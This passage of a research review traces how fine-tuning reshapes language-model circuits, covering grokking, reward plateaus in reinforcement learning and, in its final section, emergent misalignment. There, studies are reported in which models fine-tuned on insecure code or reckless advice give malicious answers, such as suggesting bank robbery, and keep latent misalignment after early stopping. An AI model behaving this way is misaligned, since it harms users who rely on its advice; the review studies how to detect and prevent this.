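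They ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the outputs of all the other heads with average values:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
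| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored close to zero. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit from scratch in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

Prakash and colleagues also copied the fine-tuned models' outputs into Llama-7B, but only for the attention heads that fetch the object. This alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Arithmetic training had therefore strengthened and enlarged a mechanism that Llama already had. They leave the question of when this happened during fine-tuning to future work.

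Llama-7B could already do two-thirds of these problems, which makes its existing circuit for them less surprising. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose arithmetic tasks that pretrained models did badly. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy at continuing number sequences, for example, from 16% to 92%. They tracked circuits across ten fine-tuning checkpoints and repeated the analysis in three models with 1.4–6.7 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they kept the 5% of connections with the largest estimated effect on the output.

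The circuits' edges (the connections) changed at two to three times the rate of their nodes (the attention heads and MLPs). Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mostly by reconnecting existing components, and less by adding new ones. In both LoRA and full fine-tuning, the changes were largest early on and shrank from checkpoint to checkpoint as accuracy improved. This looks more like gradual settling than a late jump.

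Part of the difference between edges and nodes may come from how they are counted. A node can stay in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, while an edge can be dropped if its score falls slightly below the cut-off. The circuits from the pretrained models reproduced most of those models' performance even though the models usually answered wrongly. Finding a circuit before fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model already had the ability.

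One experiment suggests that the changing connections matter. Wang and colleagues gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers where the connections changed most. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92%, compared with 82% when they gave the extra capacity to five random layers.

The two studies' results may differ mainly because their models started with different levels of skill. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which follows circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, reports that a circuit's components change less when the model is already good at the task. Attention heads often moved in and out of the circuits, while the MLPs in them hardly changed.

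### Learning to reason

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering provide another comparison, because developers train some on examples from stronger models and others by reinforcement learning. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, extracted circuits from a small mathematics model every 100 steps. During supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, many attention heads joined the circuit and most stayed. During reinforcement learning, only a few joined, and they came and went as the reward rose and fell.

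About half of the heads that joined the circuit during supervised fine-tuning had done so by step 100. This was the first checkpoint after training began, so they could have joined together or one by one. The pretrained model already contained all of these heads, and they are new only in the sense that they count as part of the circuit after fine-tuning but not before.

It is also unclear how much the new heads contributed. In a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, about two-thirds of the original circuit's heads remained active. Switching off some of the new heads lowered the model's score on a 30-question competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. Doing the same in the 7-billion-weight version raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

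*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine pairs of models, each consisting of a pretrained model and a reasoning model made from it. For each pair, the researchers found 5–15 categories of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. They then found a direction for each category that, when added to the pretrained model's internal activity, made it take that kind of step without fine-tuning.

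Both models then ran on mathematics problems, with the pretrained model writing the solutions. Where their next tokens differed, the reasoning model's activity determined which direction to add. For models trained by reinforcement learning, steering about 5–12% of the tokens this way closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the pretrained model and the reasoning model. For models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, it closed 11% of the gap.

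Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas training on another model's reasoning teaches it new ones. Their reinforcement learning result is good evidence that the steps were available in the pretrained model. The evidence that training on another model's reasoning builds new mechanisms is weaker. In the larger models trained this way, steering the pretrained model with a few fixed directions closed 15–20% of the performance gap between it and the fine-tuned model, but those directions may be too crude to activate mechanisms that were already there. The two groups of models also came from different developers, so the training method wasn't the only difference between them.

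The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning in general, citing evidence that pretrained models already contain directions for backtracking, which post-training mostly reshapes and uses.

### Circuits for new facts

A model can't already know facts about people whom researchers have just invented. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued the pretraining of four models on invented biographies. The models were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, the largest of which has 1.3 billion weights. At successive checkpoints, Ou and colleagues extracted the circuit that retrieves the new facts and measured how concentrated it was. They turned the edges' importance scores into shares p that add up to 1, then calculated the entropy,

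H = −Σ p log p.

The entropy is low when a few edges carry most of the importance. It fell throughout training, but more slowly after epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the other two models. The circuit's overlap with the final circuit rose throughout training, and also changed more slowly after the same epochs. This slowdown is the "phase shift" that Kendiukhov's review describes, from forming the circuit to optimising it.

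The circuit's make-up changed before the bend. In the GPT-2 models, the share of "mover heads", which carry information about a person to the end of the prompt, grew from almost nothing, then levelled off while the models' recall of the facts kept improving.

To test how much the choice of edges mattered, Ou and colleagues took the set of edges from one GPT-2 Small checkpoint and used it at all the others. No set's performance improved during the formation phase. Later, the sets from after the turning point ended up performing 54% better on average than those from before it. So the model needed the right connections and then further training of what they carried. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same order in models trained from scratch.

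*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) reports a less orderly process in three instruction-tuned models trained with LoRA on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia articles. In the smallest model, LLaMA-1B, most of the original circuit's edges were gone after one epoch. The loss fell steadily, but the models repeatedly learned facts and forgot them. In a 100-epoch run on a smaller set of articles, recall peaked at epochs 3–5 and then collapsed.

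The circuit results are compatible because Ou and colleagues measured overlap with the final circuit, while Mousavi and colleagues measured overlap with the starting one. A circuit can lose its old edges quickly and still approach its final form slowly. Even the rapid loss of edges may have been gradual within a single epoch, since one epoch covers thousands of articles.

### The geometry of representations

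Fine-tuning also changes the overall shape of a model's internal activity. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model effectively uses. They ran 15,000 pieces of text through each checkpoint and recorded the final layer's activity at the last token. If pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along the i-th main direction, the effective rank is

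exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the variation give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank falls to about 2.6, although the activity still varies in four directions.

Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, based on Llama-3.1, through three stages of post-training. Effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It then fell throughout reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The direction of change reversed when training switched from DPO to reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues report a continuing trend within each stage rather than a jump.

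The contraction came with less varied answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning was more likely than the DPO model to solve a problem within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve it within 256. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model use some of its existing solutions more often and others less.

Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. Effective rank also can't distinguish a new mechanism from an old one. In the gate example, opening the gate would change how much the circuit's output varies, which could change the effective rank without any new circuit forming.

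## Can a pretrained model grok while it is being fine-tuned?

Researchers have seen transformers trained from scratch on invented facts fit their training data first and generalise much later, and have tracked the mechanism that formed in between. Reports of grokking in pretrained models usually include only one or two of these three findings. In reinforcement learning, "grokking" often just means that the reward stayed near zero and then rose steeply.

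### Two-hop reasoning in models trained from scratch

To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model can look up Barack's wife, Michelle, and then Michelle's birth year, 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers have repeatedly found language models that can recall each fact in such a pair but fail to combine the two unless they write out the intermediate step.

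In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that followed arithmetic circuits during fine-tuning, studied this two-hop reasoning in eight-layer transformers. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, then trained the model on all 40,000 facts individually and on two-hop questions that drew on only 95% of them. The other 5% are called isolated facts here.

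In the main run, the training set had 7.2 two-hop questions for every fact they drew on. By about step 14,000, the model had fitted over 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on new two-hop questions was still no higher than 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. On questions that needed isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues examined the model with two methods. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, which shows which token that state most resembles. Causal tracing replaces a hidden state with the one from a slightly different question and counts how often the answer changes. Together, these revealed a circuit with three parts:

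1. The lower layers look up the first fact and place the bridge entity (Michelle) at the position of the first relation ("wife").
2. The second relation ("born in") stays at its own position until layer 5.
3. The upper layers combine the two and look up the second fact.

The bridge entity was already present when the model finished fitting its training data. This alone is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, because the model reads from left to right and has also trained on the single fact that Barack's wife is Michelle. Replacing the state that held the bridge hardly affected the answer at first, but affected it much more as grokking progressed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model first memorised whole questions and then gradually built the second lookup. This run meets all three conditions.

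The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to facts. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was no grokking. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio left the relative delay unchanged. This contradicts the idea of a critical dataset size but fits the circuit efficiency explanation. In the main run, a memorising circuit has to store about 314,000 facts and answers, while the two-hop circuit stores each fact at most twice, for a total of at most 80,000. Adding entities increases both numbers in proportion.

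The circuit also explains why the model failed on isolated facts. The upper layers store only facts that served as the second hop in training, so they have no copy of the isolated ones. In a second task, the model compared two entities, for example by age. It looked up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, and after grokking it could also compare entities using isolated facts.

### Does grokking produce a better circuit?

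*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that groks has something that a model trained on better data lacks. The study used transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, so that the second lookup can use the same stored facts as the first. The invented facts followed the same design as before, but the test questions involved isolated facts.

With no extra help, their model fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to identify the right bridge entity for test questions. Its answers became reliably correct only after about a million steps.

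Other models received extra training questions that paired isolated facts with ordinary ones. The researchers later fine-tuned the models on new facts, with these results:

| Isolated facts in two-hop training questions | Test accuracy rises late? | Finds the bridge? | Can use a new fact in the first hop after fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | often |
| In both positions | no | yes | often |
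| In the second position only | yes | no | no |

The model in the second row had learned by step 300,000, and whenever it answered a test question correctly, it had found the bridge. He and colleagues therefore hold that the reasoning path forms early for facts that the two-hop questions use, and that grokking slowly extends this path to the isolated facts rather than creating a new way of reasoning. Training on enough two-hop questions about every fact gives the same result sooner.

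The study tested for a shared path by checking whether the bridge entity could be read from the middle layers with the logit lens. Two models could both pass this test and still use the bridge entity differently, and the study did not replace the entity to see whether the answer changed. The similar results after fine-tuning give some independent support for a shared path.

In the third row, the model's accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but its middle layers did not contain the bridge. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". A plot of accuracy would not have distinguished this model from the first one.

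The fine-tuning data contained 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old ones and the two-hop questions that the old facts could answer. When a new fact came first in a question, models with the two-hop circuit often found the bridge and completed the second hop immediately. When the new fact came second, they found the bridge but couldn't complete the second hop. He et al. conclude that learning to do so would take either another period of grokking or many more examples.

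In the first case fine-tuning reused an old circuit without a delay, and in the second the circuit did not transfer. But these models had learned only invented facts, and the result may not hold for ordinary transformers, which store facts separately in each layer.

Grokking may also make it easier for a model to unlearn data later. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2026) trained image classifiers and a language transformer to forget selected data, starting from checkpoints before and after grokking. The grokked checkpoints needed fewer updates to forget the data.

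### Adding synthetic facts to real data

The ratio of two-hop questions to facts is usually low in real data. It is about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, whereas earlier work had suggested that even slow grokking needs a ratio of about 3.6. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) used a language model to write more facts and questions, and accepted that some of the facts would be false.

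For questions that compare places, they went from 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. For questions that chain two or more facts, they went from 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions. They then trained an eight-layer transformer for up to 300,000 steps and reported the best of three runs:

| Task | New ratio | Accuracy on new combinations | Accuracy on isolated facts | The same without added data |
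|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 8 | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Chaining | 6.25 | 93% | 7% | 3% |

On comparison questions, accuracy on isolated facts jumped after training accuracy had reached 100%. There was no such jump on the chaining task. Wang and colleagues found the same division with invented data, and their account of the two circuits would explain it. When the facts came as full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short statements, learning was slower and the gains on isolated facts were modest.

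Abramov and colleagues left tracking a circuit to future work. They also trained their model from scratch, although it had the same general design as GPT-2. They suggest that a pretrained model might grok sooner because it has already learned useful patterns, but their experiments don't test this.

### Circuit stability in Llama-3.2-1B

*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, studies a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B. It hypothesizes that a model groks when its circuits become more stable across the parts of a task, and forgets when they become less stable. The tasks included recalling facts, logical and commonsense reasoning, and tests for bias.

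Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, had earlier given a definition of circuit stability. It starts by dividing a task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits. The importance of a connection e in a subtask is

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)],

where L measures performance on a question. For each subtask, this gives a ranking of all the connections. The stability is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of two subtasks, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four connections, swapping the top two lowers it from 1 to 0.8. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average counts.

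Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2B, which has over 79,000 such connections, using 64 kinds of addition problem. The circuits fell into about five families. Problems with a longer first number used different circuits from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers' lengths sometimes changed the accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A model that had learned a general rule for addition should handle both cases the same way.

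A rise in stability during training would fit the idea that a general circuit replaces several narrow ones. A simpler explanation is that stability could rise as a result of higher accuracy, rather than causing it. While a model fails completely at a subtask, removing a connection hardly changes its performance, so the ranking of connections is mostly noise. Once the model succeeds, the rankings become meaningful and can start to agree.

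The workshop paper studies one model and shows only that stability and performance are associated. A stronger test would change the stability directly and check whether generalisation came sooner or later. The paper also describes grokking as the point where "memorization abruptly ends". This definition doesn't require a long delay after the model has fitted its training data, so the result is better evidence about circuits and generalisation than about grokking in the original sense.

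Other studies of pretrained models suggest that models can lose circuits slowly. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) measured how densely connected circuits were as models learned new concepts. The measures rose sharply over roughly the first 1.5 epochs and levelled off after about epoch 5. When the models later forgot the concepts, the measures rose briefly and then declined gradually. When Ou and colleagues gave their GPT-2 Small model a second set of new facts, more than 60% of the connections in its circuits changed. Repeating some of the old examples reduced the forgetting.

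### Steep reward climbs in reinforcement learning

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained model went from almost complete failure to almost complete success on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write a program, in a language invented for the experiment, that accepted only tapes with a given pattern of colours.

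The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts' rewards. If the reward is 1 for a perfect program and 0 for anything else, and every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the weights don't change. Training with this reward alone made no progress.

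Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, when fully correct programs were still extremely rare. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 steps, and then the share climbed quickly to nearly 100%. In a second experiment, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to 70%.

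These runs lack the first condition for grokking, because the model had not fitted its training data. During the plateau it was failing on its training problems too, so there was no gap between training and test performance to close. Sun and colleagues measured rewards and success rates, not the model's internals.

A simple feedback effect can produce the same curve. A model that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. As it improves, successes become more common, and it learns more from each step.

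Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. Two factors then slow learning when p is small:

- With right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives. It is about 50 times smaller at p = 0.01% than at p = 50%.
- Because of the softmax, a given change in the logits changes p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is also tiny when p is near zero.

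Multiplying the two factors gives

dp/dt = η p^1.5 (1 − p)^1.5,

where η sets the speed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives this equation for GRPO with a perfect grader, written in terms of the failure rate. With η = 1, the times are:

| Starting success rate | Reaches 1% | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43.5 | 57.8 | 63.2 | 68.5 |
| 0.01% | 180.3 | 194.6 | 200.0 | 205.3 |

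In both rows, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 10.7 units of time. When the model starts at 0.01% success, its success rate stays below 1% for almost 90% of the time it takes to reach 90%. If that wait lasted 450 steps, as in the puzzle experiment, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 27 steps. The equation is smooth throughout and has no second stable state or hidden circuit.

It is also an average, so it doesn't account for luck. Sun and colleagues' model made 768 attempts per step. At a success rate of 0.01%, it would find a correct program about once every 13 steps, and an early find could shorten the wait considerably. They also saved successful attempts and reused them when the same puzzle came up. The jump then came earlier, as the feedback account predicts, but later training was slower.

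Partial credit helps for a related reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes an all-or-nothing reward as a cliff that a continuous reward turns into a ramp. But partial credit helps only if it leads the model to complete solutions. On a harder family of puzzles, Sun and colleagues' model earned some partial credit without ever writing a fully correct program.

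The equation doesn't show whether the model had the skill before training. Even with no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate could have been about 0.02%. Training could have amplified a rare ability, exposed a hidden one (as when fine-tuning removes a wrapper), or built a new one. In one comparison, the model later succeeded on the target puzzles after practising on puzzles about colour patterns, but not after practising on equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary digits. So the model needed some of the right components as well as more successes, but the result doesn't show whether training built those components or made existing ones easier to use.

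*Rate or Fate?* also describes a sharp boundary between training settings in which the grader sometimes makes mistakes. The model's success rate eventually rises to 100% if the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and falls to zero if it accepts wrong answers more often. A slight change in the grader near this boundary can therefore reverse the outcome. The paper calls this a phase transition, but it follows from the direction of the training signal, whatever mechanism the model uses.

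### What happens inside during the wait

Other things besides the success rate might change during a plateau. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that had to follow a list of instructions in order. The model could already carry out any single instruction, but had to learn through reinforcement learning which one to attend to next. The training problems had lists of different lengths.

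When the next problems were much longer than those the model had mastered, its reward on them stayed near zero for a long time and then rose quickly. During this plateau, training on the shorter problems kept sharpening the attention pattern needed for the longer ones. This is the same kind of hidden progress that restricted loss measured in modular addition. When the lengths increased in smaller steps, the plateaus were much shorter.

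Huang and colleagues saw similar reward curves when they trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. Closely spaced lengths gave steady progress, while large gaps between lengths led to late jumps or plateaus that didn't end. A language model learning problems of mixed difficulty could therefore improve internally before its reward on the hardest ones rose, but the proof applies only to the one-layer model.

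Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the internals of a pretrained model during reinforcement learning. They saved 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it trained on mathematics problems and described them all with one shared dictionary of features. The changes were small, smooth and concentrated in about ten features in the late layers. Most of the features that grew stronger concerned the layout of an answer, such as breaks between steps and mathematical symbols. About 86% of this strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, so the change was fast at the start even though it looked gradual over the whole run.

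To test whether these features mattered, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the original model's activity. When an answer had to be both correct and in the required format, the model's accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when the format didn't count, so most of the early gain came from putting answers in a form the grader could read.

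Another 2,000 training steps did improve the reasoning somewhat, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. In a related model, the trained version solved 29 problems that the original got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The original could solve all 29 within 64 random attempts, so reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely in that experiment. Neither model began with the near-total failure that Sun and colleagues started from, so what changes inside a model during such a plateau remains an open question.

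## Does broad misalignment appear suddenly during narrow fine-tuning?

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the control experiments, in which models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not develop this behaviour.

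OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a later experiment in which GPT-4o learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model's first suggestion was freelance work before fine-tuning and robbing a bank afterward. Most answers are less dramatic. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model in the original study gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

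Emergent misalignment became the main test case for sudden change in fine-tuning partly because the runs are short and the training data contain none of the broad behaviour. Betley and colleagues also compared it to grokking. Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in a model with a very small LoRA adapter (the weights that LoRA adds), and Arnold and Lörch divided the change into behavioural phases. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of Arnold and Lörch's result, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after the largest changes in style and persona.

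### Measuring a turn in the adapter

Turner and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter, so researchers can follow a single vector, the direction it adds, through training and look for a point where it changes course. If v(t) is the vector at step t, the turn measure is the cosine of the angle between two displacements from v(t):

turn(t) = cos( v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t) ).

One displacement points to where the vector was five steps earlier, and the other points to where it will be five steps later. The measure is −1 when they point in opposite directions, as on a straight path, and +1 when they point the same way because the vector has doubled back.

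Suppose a vector of two numbers was at (0, 0) five steps ago and is now at (4, 0):

| Position five steps later | Displacement back | Displacement forward | Turn measure | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | −1 | straight on |
| (7, 4) | (−4, 0) | (3, 4) | −0.6 | turn of 53° |
| (4, 4) | (−4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | right-angled turn |
| (0, 0) | (−4, 0) | (−4, 0) | +1 | full reversal |

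The measure doesn't depend on how far the vector moves, so it can also rise when the vector merely slows down. Suppose the vector's overall path is a straight line to the right, but noise pushes the middle position up by 1. If the vector covers 4 units in five steps, the displacements from the middle position are (−4, −1) and (4, −1), and the measure is −0.88. If it covers 0.5 units, they are (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, −1), and the measure is +0.6. Researchers therefore leave out very small displacements, and the cut-off they choose affects which peaks remain.

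### Repeated cycles of bad and good data

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the turn and test whether it coincides with misalignment. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about money. Each question had a risky answer and a safe one, so they could switch between bad and good data without changing the questions.

Rao and colleagues trained on bad, then good, then bad data in some runs, and on good, then bad, then good data in others, with roughly 700 steps in each phase. Alternating the data lets researchers look for hysteresis, because bad data might affect a model differently the second time. Some runs used a rank-1 adapter, and others used higher-capacity rank-32 adapters. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps and left out displacements shorter than 0.0035. At every 25th checkpoint, they asked the model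 eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another language model judge the answers.

In the first bad phase of the rank-1 run, the turn measure spiked near step 200, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in misalignment. The later phases had no such spike, although the model's behaviour changed again when the good data began. The measure rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the swings grew larger with each phase.

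This is evidence against using the turn as a general sign of misalignment, but it has several weaknesses. Rao and colleagues compared the spike in the rank-1 run with misalignment scores from the rank-32 run, and the two runs could have changed at different times. They also used only one base model. They measured behaviour much less often than they measured the adapter, so they could have missed the exact moment when behaviour changed.

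Rao and colleagues' results on realignment are more informative, though they depended heavily on answer length. At first, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Five steps on good data, or 40 examples, removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of bad data didn't bring it back, which looked like hysteresis. After they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and bad data could misalign the model again. They saw similar patterns with medical advice. It is unclear why length had such a large effect, but a model might learn to write longer answers within a few steps, and this change of style could make the harmful advice less likely.

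Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had earlier reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4o could be realigned quickly. They took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to almost zero. When they instead used a similar amount of correct health advice, only 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code. The health data seem to have suppressed the broad misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code, much like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found.

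### Learning the task before becoming misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein studied when misalignment appears relative to when the model learns the task. They trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

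A model counted as emergently misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion with both seeds, and three others met it with one. The two models that met it with both seeds are very large, but small models can become misaligned when trained on other data. All 12 models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them on reckless medical advice.

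Each run on code had 43 steps, and the researchers saved about eight checkpoints. For each run that ended in misalignment, they found the last checkpoint at which the two copies did not differ significantly. They then measured how much of the task, writing insecure code, the model had learned by that point:

| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint without a significant difference | Share of task learned |
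|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | step 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before they became misaligned, so developers could often keep most of the new skill and avoid misalignment by stopping early. This order also resembles grokking, but DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned late only relative to its learning of the task, which was almost complete by step 8.

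Eight checkpoints can't show whether the change was abrupt. Each step used 128 examples, so the model trained on more than 500 between checkpoints. GPT-4o lost nearly all its misalignment in about 120 examples, so the whole change could have happened between two consecutive checkpoints, either abruptly or smoothly.

Using statistical significance to define the start of misalignment also makes the start depend on the number of answers. Suppose the difference between the copies grows linearly from 0 to 3 points over 40 steps, with no sudden change, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 3. With 72 answers from each copy, the average difference becomes significant at about step 13. With 720 answers it does so at about step 4, and with 7,200 at about step 1.

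The results include a similar case, in which two models with one seed each had almost the same difference, but only one difference was significant. Llama-3.1-70B had a difference of 0.99 points (p = 0.051), and Qwen3-30B-Base had a difference of 1.00 (p < 0.001). Using the *last* checkpoint without a significant difference also tends to date the difference's appearance too late, since a noisy measurement can miss a difference that already exists.

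The timing also depends on the training data. In models trained on medical advice, significant misalignment appeared, on average, after only 38.6% of the fall in training loss. Learning the task and becoming misaligned were much harder to separate in these models. Reckless medical advice is closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm and safety.

Early stopping may also leave a hidden change. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models instructions such as to act evil, then counted how often they gave misaligned completions. Under three such instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did so 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the 21–27% of the copy trained on secure code. Some of the internal change had therefore probably happened before it appeared on the ordinary test. But when told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned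 completions 45% of the time, nearer to the secure-code copy's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%.

OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested checkpoints much more often, every two steps, while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harmful medical data, the model invented facts from step 2. Its score for "evil" answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, began to rise at steps 14–16. By step 20, it reached 31 with mildly harmful data and 47 with strongly harmful data. This rise was fast for a run of several hundred steps, but the model had already started inventing facts before it. With mathematics data, the evil score started to rise only at steps 160–186 and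 stayed below 1. These are measurements of behaviour, so they don't show whether a mechanism changed at the same time.

### Narrow and general solutions

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model trained to write insecure code or give bad medical advice also changes how it answers other questions, when it could learn the narrow task alone. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that represents this narrow solution and compared it with the direction for general misalignment.

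Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. The researchers got the narrow one only by adding a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The general solution reached a lower loss, was more efficient, and was less damaged by small disturbances. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made this direction important.

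This resembles circuit efficiency, but in Varma and colleagues' account a delay arises only if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn. If the general solution is instead faster to learn, it dominates from the start, without a plateau or a switch. For example, suppose moving one unit in the general direction lowers the loss by 2, and moving one unit in the narrow direction lowers it by 1. Gradient descent moves in proportion to these slopes, so its first step goes twice as far in the general direction. That movement supplies four-fifths of the initial improvement (2 × 2 compared with 1 × 1).

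If the narrow solution were a separate state that training could reach, a different learning-rate schedule might lead the model there. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and risky financial advice. Their schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, lowered it and then restarted, or raised and lowered it repeatedly. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. They found only small differences, which shrank as they tested more answers.

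In most of their experiments, each halving of the training loss added roughly the same amount of misalignment. They found no boundary where models moved from a narrow solution to a general one. These results are consistent with a gradual change, but they don't show that the narrow solution is unreachable, since Soligo and colleagues reached it with their penalty.

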